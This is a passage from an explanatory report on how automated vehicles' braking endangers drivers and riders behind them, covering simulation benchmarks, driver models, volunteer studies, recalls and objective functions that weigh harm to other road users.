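Consent is also hard to define on a public road. The tailgater chose to follow closely and the motorcyclist chose to ride, but neither chose to share the road with a vehicle that might brake for no reason. A passenger in the car behind, who might be a child, has the strongest claim not to have consented to any of these risks. But if using the road doesn't count as consent, people never agreed to the risks from human drivers either, and the extra weight should apply to those risks too when automated vehicles are compared with human drivers.

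Human drivers can leave such questions unsettled. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) points out that people resolve conflicts between road users case by case, while automated vehicles need resolutions encoded across a whole fleet. The 18 experts interviewed for the paper consistently put safety first when discussing how to overtake a cyclist. That priority helps when the choice is between safety and getting a passenger to a meeting on time, but choosing when a car should brake means weighing one person's safety against another's. Giving everyone's safety equal weight is the best default there, because the software doesn't then have to judge strangers by the following distance they leave.

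## Testing for harm to others before release

Before release, a developer has few crashes to count, so any forecast of net harm has to come from tests. Many common tests leave out the driver behind. Some count only the collisions the system causes, and others use simulated traffic that can't react when the system brakes.

### Why a clean test result can mislead

The simplest pass mark is that the vehicle hits nothing, which a parked car would achieve. Test designers therefore usually require some progress as well. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give each simulated drive a score between 0 and 1. The score is zero if the vehicle causes an at-fault collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it is

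0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment with the lane + 0.3 × staying centred.

A collision of any kind ends the drive, so a vehicle that someone hits before it reaches its goal still scores zero. But the formula doesn't measure what other drivers had to do to avoid a collision. If the vehicle's braking forces the driver behind to make an emergency stop, the vehicle loses at most the fifth of the score that depends on comfort.

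Other tests exempt crashes in which the software's vehicle is hit from behind. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests how driving software reacts to sudden hazards. Under its rules, the software is not at fault if its vehicle has stopped, or is hit from behind by the other road user while moving forwards. This test rule applies the fault-only score described earlier.

The exemption exists because many tests replay recorded traffic, in which everyone except the vehicle under test repeats what they did on the day. If that vehicle slows where the original one didn't, the recorded car behind drives into it. Counting these collisions would penalise almost any braking. *OnCue* (2026) examines 148 encounters, 109 of which involved someone following from behind, so it also reports tests in which the followers could brake but saw the vehicle's movements with a delay of either 0.1 or 1 second.

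Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, built 2,636 scenarios to test replay when an automated vehicle departs from its recorded path, for example by changing lanes or slowing down. In replay, where everyone else repeats their recorded movements, the vehicle was in at least one collision in 83% of the scenarios. The researchers had chosen cases in which other people would need to react, so 83% isn't a typical rate. But replay can't distinguish a stop that any driver could have handled from one that would have injured somebody, because the simulated vehicle behind doesn't brake in either case.

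### Simulated drivers who react

The usual alternative is to control the surrounding traffic with a model of a human driver. The most common is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a driver's acceleration at

a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the driver's speed and v₀ is the speed the driver wants to reach. The gap to the vehicle ahead is s, and s* is the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and with how fast the two vehicles are closing. The constant a sets how strongly the driver accelerates, and δ sets how the acceleration decreases near v₀. The driver speeds up to v₀ on an empty road and brakes when s falls below s*.

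In its basic form, this simulated driver reacts instantly and never looks away, so it is poorly suited to finding crashes caused by surprise. Jin found other faults in the standard models. The Intelligent Driver Model can take more than 1,000 metres to brake, and the Gipps model, also common, fails in ordinary situations such as stopping at a traffic light. Jin wants safety certification to test whether an automated vehicle keeps enough distance for an emergency stop by the car ahead. That test would be useful, but it covers the automated vehicle only as a follower. A test for harm to people behind the automated vehicle depends on how realistic the simulated human follower is.

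The choice of driver model can change the results a great deal. On difficult scenes, one planner tested by Distelzweig and colleagues scored 60 out of 100 among drivers controlled by the kind of software it had trained against, but 47 among Intelligent Driver Model drivers. Another scored 34 in aggressive traffic and 17 in cautious traffic. A developer should therefore test with several kinds of driver. Even their benchmark replays recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, so it can't show how a cyclist behind the vehicle would respond to its braking.

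Simulated drivers also need to make mistakes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each one a small chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. They adjust the chances of different errors until the simulation produces about the same mix of crashes as real traffic. In a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

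At that rate, a tester would wait a long time for a crash. The researchers therefore make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If a lapse of attention is 1,000 times as likely in the simulation as on the road, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. This keeps the average correct while requiring far fewer simulated miles.

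However, the method makes dangerous behaviour more common only for the driver most likely to collide with the automated vehicle, so crashes between two other vehicles, like the one on US 101, stay about as rare as they are on real roads. The method also assumes that the automated vehicle drives like a person when it chooses which moments to make more dangerous. It may therefore concentrate on moments that would be dangerous for a human driver, and rarely create situations in which the software brakes unnecessarily while the driver behind is inattentive.

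### When the simulator has never seen the behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2017. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion. The developer then changes the policy, and the new one has a 1 in 100 million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old policy never produced it. Its accuracy for the old policy is no evidence that it is accurate for the new one.

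The researchers checked the Michigan simulation against crashes in ordinary traffic, so the close match between 2.93 and 3.00 doesn't show that the simulated drivers would respond realistically to a car that stops at a green light.

The objection matters most when a developer wants to certify a tiny absolute crash rate. Comparing two ways of braking is easier, because the simulation only has to rank them correctly. A developer can also have volunteers in a driving simulator follow a vehicle that behaves oddly, record how they react, and give the simulated followers those reactions. The developer has to repeat this whenever the vehicle starts behaving in a new way.

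### Passing by keeping far away

A test that checks only for collisions can miss other problems, as an October 2026 assessment of Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system popular with researchers, shows. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic, and passed it on a skill only if it had no collision in any run.

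In the car-following test, Autoware began at rest behind another car, which moved off, held a steady speed and then braked to a stop. The researchers ran 40 versions of this sequence three times each, and Autoware passed with no collisions. They also compared its behaviour with ranges they considered normal, based partly on studies of human drivers.

| Measure | Autoware.Universe | Normal range |
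|---|---|---|
| Delay before moving off | 1.9 to 2.9 s | 0.8 to 2.0 s |
| Smallest time headway at steady speed | 5.54 to 9.40 s (median 8.51 s) | 0.9 to 2.2 s |
| Gap when it began to brake | 17.3 to 59.6 m | 5 to 10 m |
| Gap after stopping | 7.42 to 7.75 m | 1 to 3 m |

Autoware's headway was "ultra-conservative" in every run, meaning that it exceeded the 3 seconds driving manuals recommend. At 8.3 metres per second, the speed Autoware chose on an empty road, a headway of 8.51 seconds is a gap of about 71 metres. Judged only by the pass mark, this performance would look as good as a skilled driver's, and better than that of a driver who kept a normal distance and had one collision in 120 runs.

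Liu and colleagues report caution separately from competence, so a system that passes with normal margins looks different from one that passes by staying far away. They also compare how hard a system brakes with how hard it needs to. When another car cut in, Autoware braked at about 2 metres per second squared in almost every run, even though the braking needed to avoid a collision ranged from 0.11 to 4.88. It overreacted to mild cut-ins and came close to hitting the other car in the most severe one. Most following vehicles can handle braking that gentle, but software that braked at a harder fixed rate could be dangerous.

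A system that is cautious in one situation can also be unsafe in another. Autoware failed at eight of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and it never steered to avoid an oncoming car that strayed into its lane. In simulated city traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

A caution rating does not measure harm to others. Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect may cause crashes from behind, but the car-following test had no vehicle behind Autoware. An 8.5-second headway may annoy the driver behind, but it also gives Autoware plenty of room to brake gently, which would protect that driver. Testers can use the rating to decide which behaviours to examine, but they need a test with following vehicles to find out whether those behaviours endanger the people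 in them.

The simulated city traffic did include followers, and it revealed two kinds of needless stop that the scripted tests hadn't. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout after planning a new path around another car, a fault its developers have since fixed. It also stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of making it rely on its own sensors. This simplified the test but meant that Autoware couldn't brake for an object that wasn't there. A system prone to phantom braking could therefore do well in the same test.

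### Putting people in the other cars

Tests with volunteers can reveal effects that a driver model would miss. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) studied the people who share the road with an automated vehicle. They had 20 drivers merge in pairs on a simulated motorway while wearing virtual-reality headsets.

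Each participant drove 40 trials, half against the other participant and half against an automated vehicle. The vehicle's controller planned its movements by predicting how the human driver would respond to them. Participants drove on the motorway in half the trials and joined from the ramp in the other half. The researchers told them that they were always driving against each other.

Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the automated vehicle and 1% of trials between two people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only 11 collisions in the first group and three in the second, the experiment was too small to show that the controller was as safe as a human driver.

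The other measures showed clearer differences. Participants, who pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, tended to feel less safe after merging with the automated vehicle. Eye tracking showed that they looked at it for significantly longer than at a human-driven car. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, without knowing that the colours identified the automated ones. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

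Of the people who noticed a difference, five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious. A simulator with one average driver would not reproduce both responses. The longer glances also matter, because a driver watching a confusing vehicle nearby has less attention for the car in front. Scarì and colleagues didn't measure whether this made other crashes more likely.

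Several features of the experiment limit how widely the results apply. The simulated cars had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see each other, and the headsets tired them. Most participants were students and researchers at one university. The questionnaire's mention of colours may have encouraged them to report differences. The researchers had adapted and retuned the controller for their simulator, so some of its awkwardness may have come from the tuning. The experiment tested merging, not sudden braking in front of a following car, although the same method would work for that.

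### When a remote driver loses the connection

A remote driver controls a car over a radio link. If the link fails and the car can't drive itself, it has to stop. Many designs make it brake to a standstill at once. This reduces the chance of hitting something ahead, but the driver behind can't see that the connection has failed.

In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this fallback stop against real following distances. They took about 186,000 starting scenes of one vehicle following another from drone recordings of a straight urban road in Germany. In each, they simulated the front vehicle losing its connection and varied the follower's reaction time.

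The tests used two models of the following vehicle. One brakes at 3.41 metres per second squared as soon as the reaction time is over. The other, the Intelligent Driver Model with the same reaction time, tends to brake less hard at first. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

| Follower's reaction time | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s²: constant-braking follower | Intelligent Driver Model follower | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s²: constant-braking follower | Intelligent Driver Model follower |
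|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

The basic Intelligent Driver Model assumes that drivers react instantly, so a developer who used it to test the same fallback stop would find almost no danger and conclude that the stop was safe for people behind. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is plausible for an unexplained stop, more than a quarter of following drivers would hit the vehicle.

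Both vehicles brake equally hard in the first column of results, so the 27.4% is roughly the share of scenes where the following vehicle was less than 1.5 seconds behind. The result depends much more on how closely people follow than on anything unusual about remote driving.

Braking half as hard cuts the collision rate from 27.4% to 6.2% at that reaction time. But it also doubles the distance the vehicle travels with nobody steering before it stops, from about 28 to 56 metres at 50 km/h. The simulation included nothing ahead of the vehicle, so it can't show which way of braking does less harm overall.

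The percentages are shares of recorded scenes, not forecasts of crashes. Many scenes are consecutive moments from the same pair of vehicles, and the researchers didn't estimate how often a connection fails or how often another vehicle is close behind when it does. The simulated following vehicles couldn't swerve or use automatic emergency braking. The study included only cars and vans as following vehicles and left out scenes with a motorcycle or bicycle beside or between the two vehicles, so it didn't test the situations that led to the Zoox recall.

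Brettin and colleagues note that a lorry behind could make such a crash much more severe. If the lorry driver stops in time but the next driver doesn't, the remotely driven car has caused a collision without being hit. They add that Germany's rules for remote driving require a system for reaching a safer state, but don't specify what it must be able to do. A fallback stop is easy to overlook in testing because engineers usually treat it as the safe outcome when something else goes wrong. The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan, which reportedly began with a lost connection, suggests that such stops need testing like any other manoeuvre.

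### A test plan

No published test covers everything that matters, but a developer could combine the best parts of several. The combined test should start with following drivers at the headways people keep on the roads where the system will operate, including the shortest common ones, because an average following driver can usually stop in time. Reaction times should vary from about 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects the stop to 2.5 seconds for one who is slow to notice it.

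Some of the road users following the vehicle should be motorcyclists and cyclists. They should approach faster than the vehicle, ride near the edge of its lane, begin to overtake and cross behind it. The Las Vegas and San Francisco crashes would make good starting scenarios, with small changes to each person's speed and position.

The tester should repeat the same stop when the driver behind can see the cause, when the automated vehicle blocks the view of it, and when there is no cause. Experiments with volunteers in a driving simulator can measure how much longer people take to react when they see no reason for the stop. The volunteers should drive long enough between stops that they don't start to expect the next one. The tests also need realistic sensor errors, because without them the automated vehicle may never brake unnecessarily.

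In each run, the tester should record how hard the follower has to brake to avoid a collision. Suppose the follower travels at speed u with a gap g and a reaction time ρ, while the vehicle ahead brakes from speed v at a rate B until it stops. The follower's required deceleration is

u² ÷ 2(g + v²/2B − uρ)

provided that the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. If the bracket is zero or negative, no amount of braking can prevent the crash.

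In the earlier two-car example, both cars travel at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the follower reacts in 1.5 seconds. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the follower must brake at 10 to avoid a collision, which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. If the front car brakes at 3, the follower must brake at only 3.75. Testers can use this required braking to find a problem long before anyone crashes, because it distinguishes a follower who barely stopped from one who slowed comfortably.

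The tester needs to estimate the injuries in runs that end in a collision. Liu and colleagues sort simulated crashes by the difference in speed at impact, with the most severe group above 15 mph. This measure is a reasonable start for cars, but the tester needs separate estimates for riders that include the risk of falling into traffic. The tester can then enter the estimated injuries ahead and behind into the net-harm formula.

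For comparison, testers should also expose the same followers to the same hazards behind two reference drivers, an attentive human and the previous version of the software. A system is worrying if its followers have to brake much harder than those behind a reference driver and harm ahead is no lower.

### Checking the forecast on the road

After a cautious release, the developer should compare near misses with what the simulator predicted for the same stops. An automated vehicle's sensors can record the gap behind it, how quickly the driver behind reacted, and whether that driver braked hard or swerved. If real drivers react later than simulated ones, the simulator is underestimating the danger, the failure Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about.

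Near misses are useful because they happen more often than crashes. If drivers behind the automated vehicle had to brake dangerously hard 1,000 times as often as they crashed into it, a developer would need only a thousandth of the mileage to record as many near misses as crashes.

But near misses may not predict crashes well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that the usual relationship between the two would hold in rare, difficult cases. Drivers who brake hard behind a robotaxi have noticed it slowing, while those most likely to hit it may be looking at their phones and not brake at all. Developers should therefore keep comparing near misses with crashes as mileage grows.

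### Warning signs and ways to game the measures

A good average could hide several warning signs. One is a perfect pass rate combined with extreme margins, as with Autoware's following distance. Another is braking that hardly varies with the size of the danger. A tester should also worry if the results depend heavily on one driver model, if most of the predicted injuries fall on riders, or if followers cope well with visible hazards but not with unexplained stops.

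A developer under pressure to release could also improve the numbers without making anyone safer.

| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions by the system | Drive very slowly or stop whenever in doubt | Report caution and harm to followers separately |
| Followers' required deceleration | Brake too gently for people ahead | Count injuries ahead in the same runs |
| Braking events above a threshold | Brake just below the threshold | Publish the full range of braking |
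| Near misses per mile | Add miles on empty roads | Count near misses per stop with someone close behind |
| Simulated crashes from behind | Give followers long headways or quick reactions | Have an outside body set both from recorded traffic |
| Comparison with a reference driver | Choose a poor driver | Fix the reference before testing |

Developers can also tune software to pass a known set of scenarios, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned. The Michigan researchers make such tuning harder by randomly changing the surrounding traffic on every lap. An outside tester could also keep some scenarios secret and replace them after each use.

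## Changing the behaviour without losing the protection

If tests or crashes show that a vehicle's braking endangers the people behind it, the developer has to change the braking without putting the people ahead at greater risk. Stops for dangers that don't exist are the easiest to give up, because they protect nobody.

### Fewer false alarms

Cruise and Zoox both took this approach in their recalls. Cruise updated its perception, prediction and planning software during 2023, and again while its fleet was off the road between October 2023 and May 2024. It wrote that the updates had "significantly reduced the risk" of unexpected braking with someone close behind, and it presented data on the improvement to NHTSA. The agency closed its Zoox investigation in April 2025 after analysing the company's data on its fix (Varghese, *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*, 2025).

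Both companies therefore gave the regulator evidence that the fixes worked, but the public documents contain no figures and don't show whether the vehicles still brake as reliably for real dangers. A developer can reduce false alarms by making better predictions, or merely by requiring more certainty before the vehicle brakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet passes 10,000 cyclists, ten of whom swerve into its path.

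| Software | Hard stops | Needless stops | Swerving cyclists it brakes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 191 | 9 of 10 |
| Same predictions, more certainty required | 50 | 43 | 7 of 10 |
| Better predictions | 50 | 41 | 9 of 10 |

Both changes remove more than three-quarters of the needless stops, but only better predictions keep the protection for cyclists. A company that published only the fall in needless braking would look almost equally good with either change.

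Fewer false alarms also can't prevent a rear-end crash when the vehicle had to stop. NHTSA classified 412 crashes in which someone ran into the back of a vehicle with its automated driving system engaged, and many happened at red lights or in traffic jams.

### Matching the braking to the danger

Most possible dangers fall somewhere between certain and imaginary, so a developer can also make the vehicle's response depend on how serious the danger is. May Mobility made such a change after a crash in Arlington, Texas, in December 2025. According to May Mobility's *Report 30413-13468* (2026), which Platform Aeronaut copied from NHTSA's data, the vehicle had begun to turn right on a green light when a pedestrian entered the crosswalk from the other side of the junction. The software's crosswalk rule makes the vehicle yield if it can stop in time without exceeding a braking limit. The vehicle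 could stop within that limit, so it braked. The driver behind kept accelerating for another 2.5 seconds and hit it at about 14 mph. The company reported no injuries.

May Mobility's operators then drove through every junction manually until 12 January, when the company received a software change that reduced what it calls "the 3.5 m/s2 parameter". The company wanted the change to stop the vehicle from braking for pedestrians still far from its lane. The report doesn't include the new value.

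The parameter appears to be the braking limit in the crosswalk rule. If so, lowering it makes the vehicle yield less often rather than more gently. With a limit of 3.5 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second can stop if the crosswalk is at least 3.6 metres away. With a limit of 2, it would need 6.25 metres, and at any shorter distance it would drive on. That is reasonable if the pedestrian is on the far side of the road, but the vehicle needs a separate rule that allows harder braking when someone is about to step into the lane. The report covers only one crash, so it can't show whether such crashes became rarer.

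The vehicle's response can also depend on who is behind it. Platform Aeronaut's collection includes another May Mobility crash in Arlington that month, in which the vehicle was turning with someone close behind and detected a significant risk of hitting the kerb. It braked at 3.5 metres per second squared to soften the impact, although this made a collision from behind likely. Hitting a kerb at low speed usually damages a wheel at worst, so software that gave proper weight to the people behind would probably have braked more gently and risked hitting the kerb harder.

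In *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, Chen, Gong and Yang (2025) trained braking software to respond to vehicles both ahead and behind. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. The software controlled the middle of three vehicles, using the gaps between them and the speed and acceleration of all three. The score was based on collisions and the distances between the vehicles. When all three slowed on a simulated highway, the software succeeded in 99% of runs, compared with 36.77% for a method based on federal speed guidance.

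The difference is large, but it doesn't show how much the view to the rear contributed, because the two methods differ in other ways. Training the same software without information about the vehicle behind would give a fairer comparison.

### When watching the rear causes the braking

Information about the person behind can also make a vehicle brake needlessly. In the Zoox recall, NHTSA (2025) said the vehicle might brake hard when, for example, a motorcyclist approached rapidly from behind. Two of the three causes Cruise listed also involved someone following closely. Software that ignored everyone behind would not have braked for these reasons.

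A developer can reduce this problem by limiting how the software uses the information. For example, the software could respond to a road user behind by braking more gently but never harder, at least until that person had drawn level with the vehicle. However, the vehicle would then be slower to make room for a rider who really was about to overtake and cut in.

Another limit would protect people ahead. The software would first calculate the minimum braking needed to stop before the hazard, then consider the follower only when choosing among rates at least that high. In the earlier two-car example, this rule would allow gentler braking for an obstacle 30 metres away. If the obstacle were only 20 metres away, the car would have to brake hard enough to stop in time, even if that raised the risk to the follower. Ranking the two duties this way avoids the contradictory demands that worried the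 designers of RSS.

Errors in sensing the car behind would then do less damage. If the sensors detected a car that wasn't there, the vehicle would brake more gently than it could have, but it would still stop in time. Sensing errors are likely. Chen and colleagues had to correct the positions they got from a rear camera, which were less accurate for distant vehicles, and Cruise's sensors had trouble with very close ones.

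### Slowing earlier, signalling and choosing where to stop

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes production emergency braking systems that brake at the last feasible moment, and later rules that delay full braking for comfort. Waiting avoids many false alarms, because the vehicle doesn't brake for a cyclist who turns out not to swerve. But if the danger is real, the vehicle has to brake very hard, which gives the driver behind the least chance of stopping in time.

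Slowing gently while waiting can help with both problems. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs one more second to tell whether a cyclist will enter its lane 25 metres ahead. If it holds its speed for that second, it must then brake at 3.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared during that second, it needs only 2.3 afterwards, and its brake lights come on a second sooner. If the cyclist rides straight on, it has slowed by only 1.5 metres per second. However, a vehicle that does this for every cyclist will be slow, and drivers behind may learn to ignore its brake lights.

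Clearer signals could help people further back. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains how reaction times add up along a line of vehicles. If three drivers each take 1.25 seconds to react to the vehicle directly ahead, the third starts braking 3.75 seconds after the first vehicle. A radio message from the first vehicle could alert all three drivers at once, so each could start braking after about 1.25 seconds. A motorcyclist without a receiver would not benefit.

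A vehicle's movements can also make it clearer what it is about to do. Naumann and colleagues designed a planner to produce movements that other people can easily understand. Its plans are based on the assumption that other drivers will cooperate, but it checks whether they are doing so and keeps a safe alternative ready in case they don't. A vehicle using this planner needn't stop every time it is unclear who will go first, but the researchers tested it only in simulation.

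A shorter hesitation might have helped in another crash in Platform Aeronaut's collection. A May Mobility vehicle stopped at a yield sign and waited to confirm that an oncoming vehicle would not turn across its path. The driver behind didn't stop, and the May Mobility operator pressed the accelerator to get away but couldn't avoid the collision. Brighter brake lights may do little for a driver who is watching for a gap in traffic, but predicting the oncoming vehicle's path faster would have shortened the wait.

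Where a vehicle makes a fallback stop can matter more than how it brakes. A vehicle that can still detect its surroundings and steer could continue slowly to a shoulder or an exit. If its sensors have failed, moving may be more dangerous than staying where it is. A developer can make this choice easier by giving the vehicle enough backup equipment to reach a safe place and by avoiding routes with no safe place nearby.

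### Counting other people in the objective

Each of these remedies corrects a particular behaviour. A more general remedy is to change the software's objective, since the software tends to brake in whatever way scores best on its developers' measures.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a driving-simulation contest. Its designers added an emergency braking rule because at-fault collisions, mainly with slower vehicles ahead, lost their software more points than anything else. Part of the rule stopped the vehicle from accelerating if it was within three seconds of a collision, which caused some extra interventions in drives that had gone well without it. The scoring favoured this caution, because being hit from behind didn't reduce the score to zero and a vehicle could earn full marks for progress after covering 80% of the reference distance. The designers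 warned that causing rear-end collisions would be a severe hazard on real roads.

An objective that includes other people has the form

S + λO

and the software chooses the plan for which this is lowest. S is the plan's cost to the vehicle and its passengers, such as delay, discomfort and their risk of injury. O is its cost to everyone else, and λ is the weight on that cost. If λ is 0, the software ignores other people, and if it is 1, their costs count as much as its passengers' do.

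Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, defined O as the extra cost that a plan imposes on another driver. If D is the driver's cost under the plan and A is the driver's cost in some alternative, then O is

max(0, D − A).

Subtracting A avoids penalising the vehicle for costs the driver would have faced anyway, since such penalties could make it too timid. The researchers tried three alternatives, in which the automated car is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or keeps doing what it was doing.

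The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right while an automated car approached from the left. When the alternative was the car carrying on as before, the car went first, because the driver would have had to slow down anyway. Under the other two alternatives, the car let the driver go first.

In other simulations, a higher λ made the car leave more room when it merged in front of someone, or merge behind them instead. In one, the car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the driver it was being courteous to could get past. One might expect this from software that counts the inconvenience to one person and ignores the inconvenience to another. The researchers accept that the manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads.

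Sun and colleagues also studied 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway. They fitted two models to 100 of them, one with the courtesy term and one without, and tested both on the other 53. The model with the courtesy term produced paths that were closer to the real ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind. This suggests that people consider the driver behind when they change lanes.

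It doesn't settle what λ should be, because a developer may want its vehicles to be more courteous than people are. The researchers suggest a higher value when there are no passengers, which would suit an empty robotaxi. A more serious weakness is that their method gives the car the other driver's cost function and assumes that the driver will respond optimally. A driver surprised by sudden braking doesn't, so the car would underestimate the harm.

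*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing routes. Each automated vehicle counts its own travel time plus a weight times the total delay it causes everyone else, which is measured against a simulation without that vehicle. If the vehicle helps one driver by delaying another, the total includes that delay too. But running a second simulation is easier when choosing a route than in the moment before braking.

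### Social value orientation

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, expressed the weight on other people as an angle, which psychologists call social value orientation. A driver with angle φ tries to maximise

r₁ cos φ + r₂ sin φ

where r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's. At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts. A driver with a negative angle prefers the other to do worse. For angles from 0° up to, but not including, 90°, this is equivalent to a λ of tan φ, so an angle of 30° gives other people a weight of about 0.58.

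The researchers used the angle mainly to predict how human drivers would move. They studied 92 merges recorded on an American motorway and estimated each driver's angle from the driver's movements. Using these estimates reduced the prediction error by 25% compared with a model in which drivers didn't respond to each other. A model in which drivers responded to each other but were all selfish reduced it by 5%.

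Better predictions could help a vehicle avoid unnecessary stops, but the researchers tested automated merging and left turns only in simulation. The estimates were also uncertain until the two vehicles were interacting strongly, which may be too late to find out whether a motorcyclist behind will back off.

### Sharing risk among road users

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that calculates each road user's risk by multiplying the chance of a collision by the expected harm. The planner then looks for a path that keeps the total risk low, spreads it evenly and limits the worst possible harm. It gives less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger, and normally treats a driver who runs into another vehicle from behind as responsible.

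The researchers compared the new planner with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The automated vehicle's own risk was similar under both, but the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the new planner. The harm to other people in the crashes that occurred was about the same, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes. They left out the discount for responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle, so the experiment doesn't show how the discount would affect drivers behind it.

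In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that this planner estimates risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view. Another driver may not be able to see the vehicle or guess what it will do. Their own planner therefore also estimates the risk from each road user's point of view. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios with three settings, which minimised the vehicle's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two.

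Compared with the selfish setting, the average setting raised the vehicle's risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. The setting that considered only other people gave the worst overall result, because it put the vehicle at much greater risk and often did little more for anyone else. With the average setting, the vehicle merged into a narrow gap when others could easily predict its path, but slowed down and merged further back when they couldn't.

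These are changes in a calculated score, not in injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues manually set how uncertain other drivers were about the vehicle, and those drivers followed fixed paths regardless of what the vehicle did. As with the earlier planner, the results can't show whether a real driver behind would have stopped in time.

### Hard cases

Drivers can exploit an objective that counts harm to others. If a driver follows half a second behind a robotaxi to make it hurry, every plan that involves slowing down looks dangerous, so the robotaxi might speed up or drive through a yellow light. The tailgater saves time, and other drivers may learn to do the same.

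Geisslinger and colleagues' discount would make such a threat less effective. They also hope it would discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of vehicles they know will stop. But it would reduce protection for ordinary followers too. The follower's risk should probably affect only how gently the robotaxi brakes, not whether it stops at the light, so that tailgating saves no time. A truck with failed brakes would be an exception, because moving out of its way could save lives.

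Protecting a motorcyclist behind can also endanger a pedestrian ahead. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 10 metres per second with a motorcyclist close behind, and a pedestrian may step out 12 metres ahead. If the robotaxi brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 8.3 metres, but the motorcyclist has, say, a 1 in 20 chance of hitting it. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the motorcyclist is safe, but if the pedestrian steps out, the robotaxi will hit them at about 12 mph.

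If the two injuries would be equally bad, braking at 6 is better than braking at 3 when the pedestrian's chance of stepping out is above 1 in 20. But braking at 4.2 would stop the robotaxi about 10 centimetres short of the pedestrian and might give the motorcyclist enough room. The software should look for a compromise like this before it trades one person's safety against another's.

Overestimating the risk to the motorcyclist behind can put the pedestrian in danger. If the true chance of a crash behind is 1 in 100 and the software estimates 1 in 20, it may brake too gently for a pedestrian who has a 1 in 50 chance of stepping out. Always braking hard enough to stop before the pedestrian would prevent this, but more motorcyclists would then crash behind vehicles that braked for pedestrians who never stepped out.

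### More assertive driving

Waymo has changed how its vehicles drive in general, not only how they brake. Bindley reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". They now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said more assertive driving was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that vehicles become disruptive when they are too passive. One regular passenger, who had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, was now happy to take a Waymo downtown.

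Waymo also says assertiveness makes its vehicles more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. That could help following drivers, who expect the vehicle ahead to drive like a person. But some of the new behaviour seems less predictable. Bindley described a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling and another that made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno in September 2025.

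Pedestrians may bear some of the risk of less cautious driving. A man told Bindley that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of it. WDEF reported that an engineering professor saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

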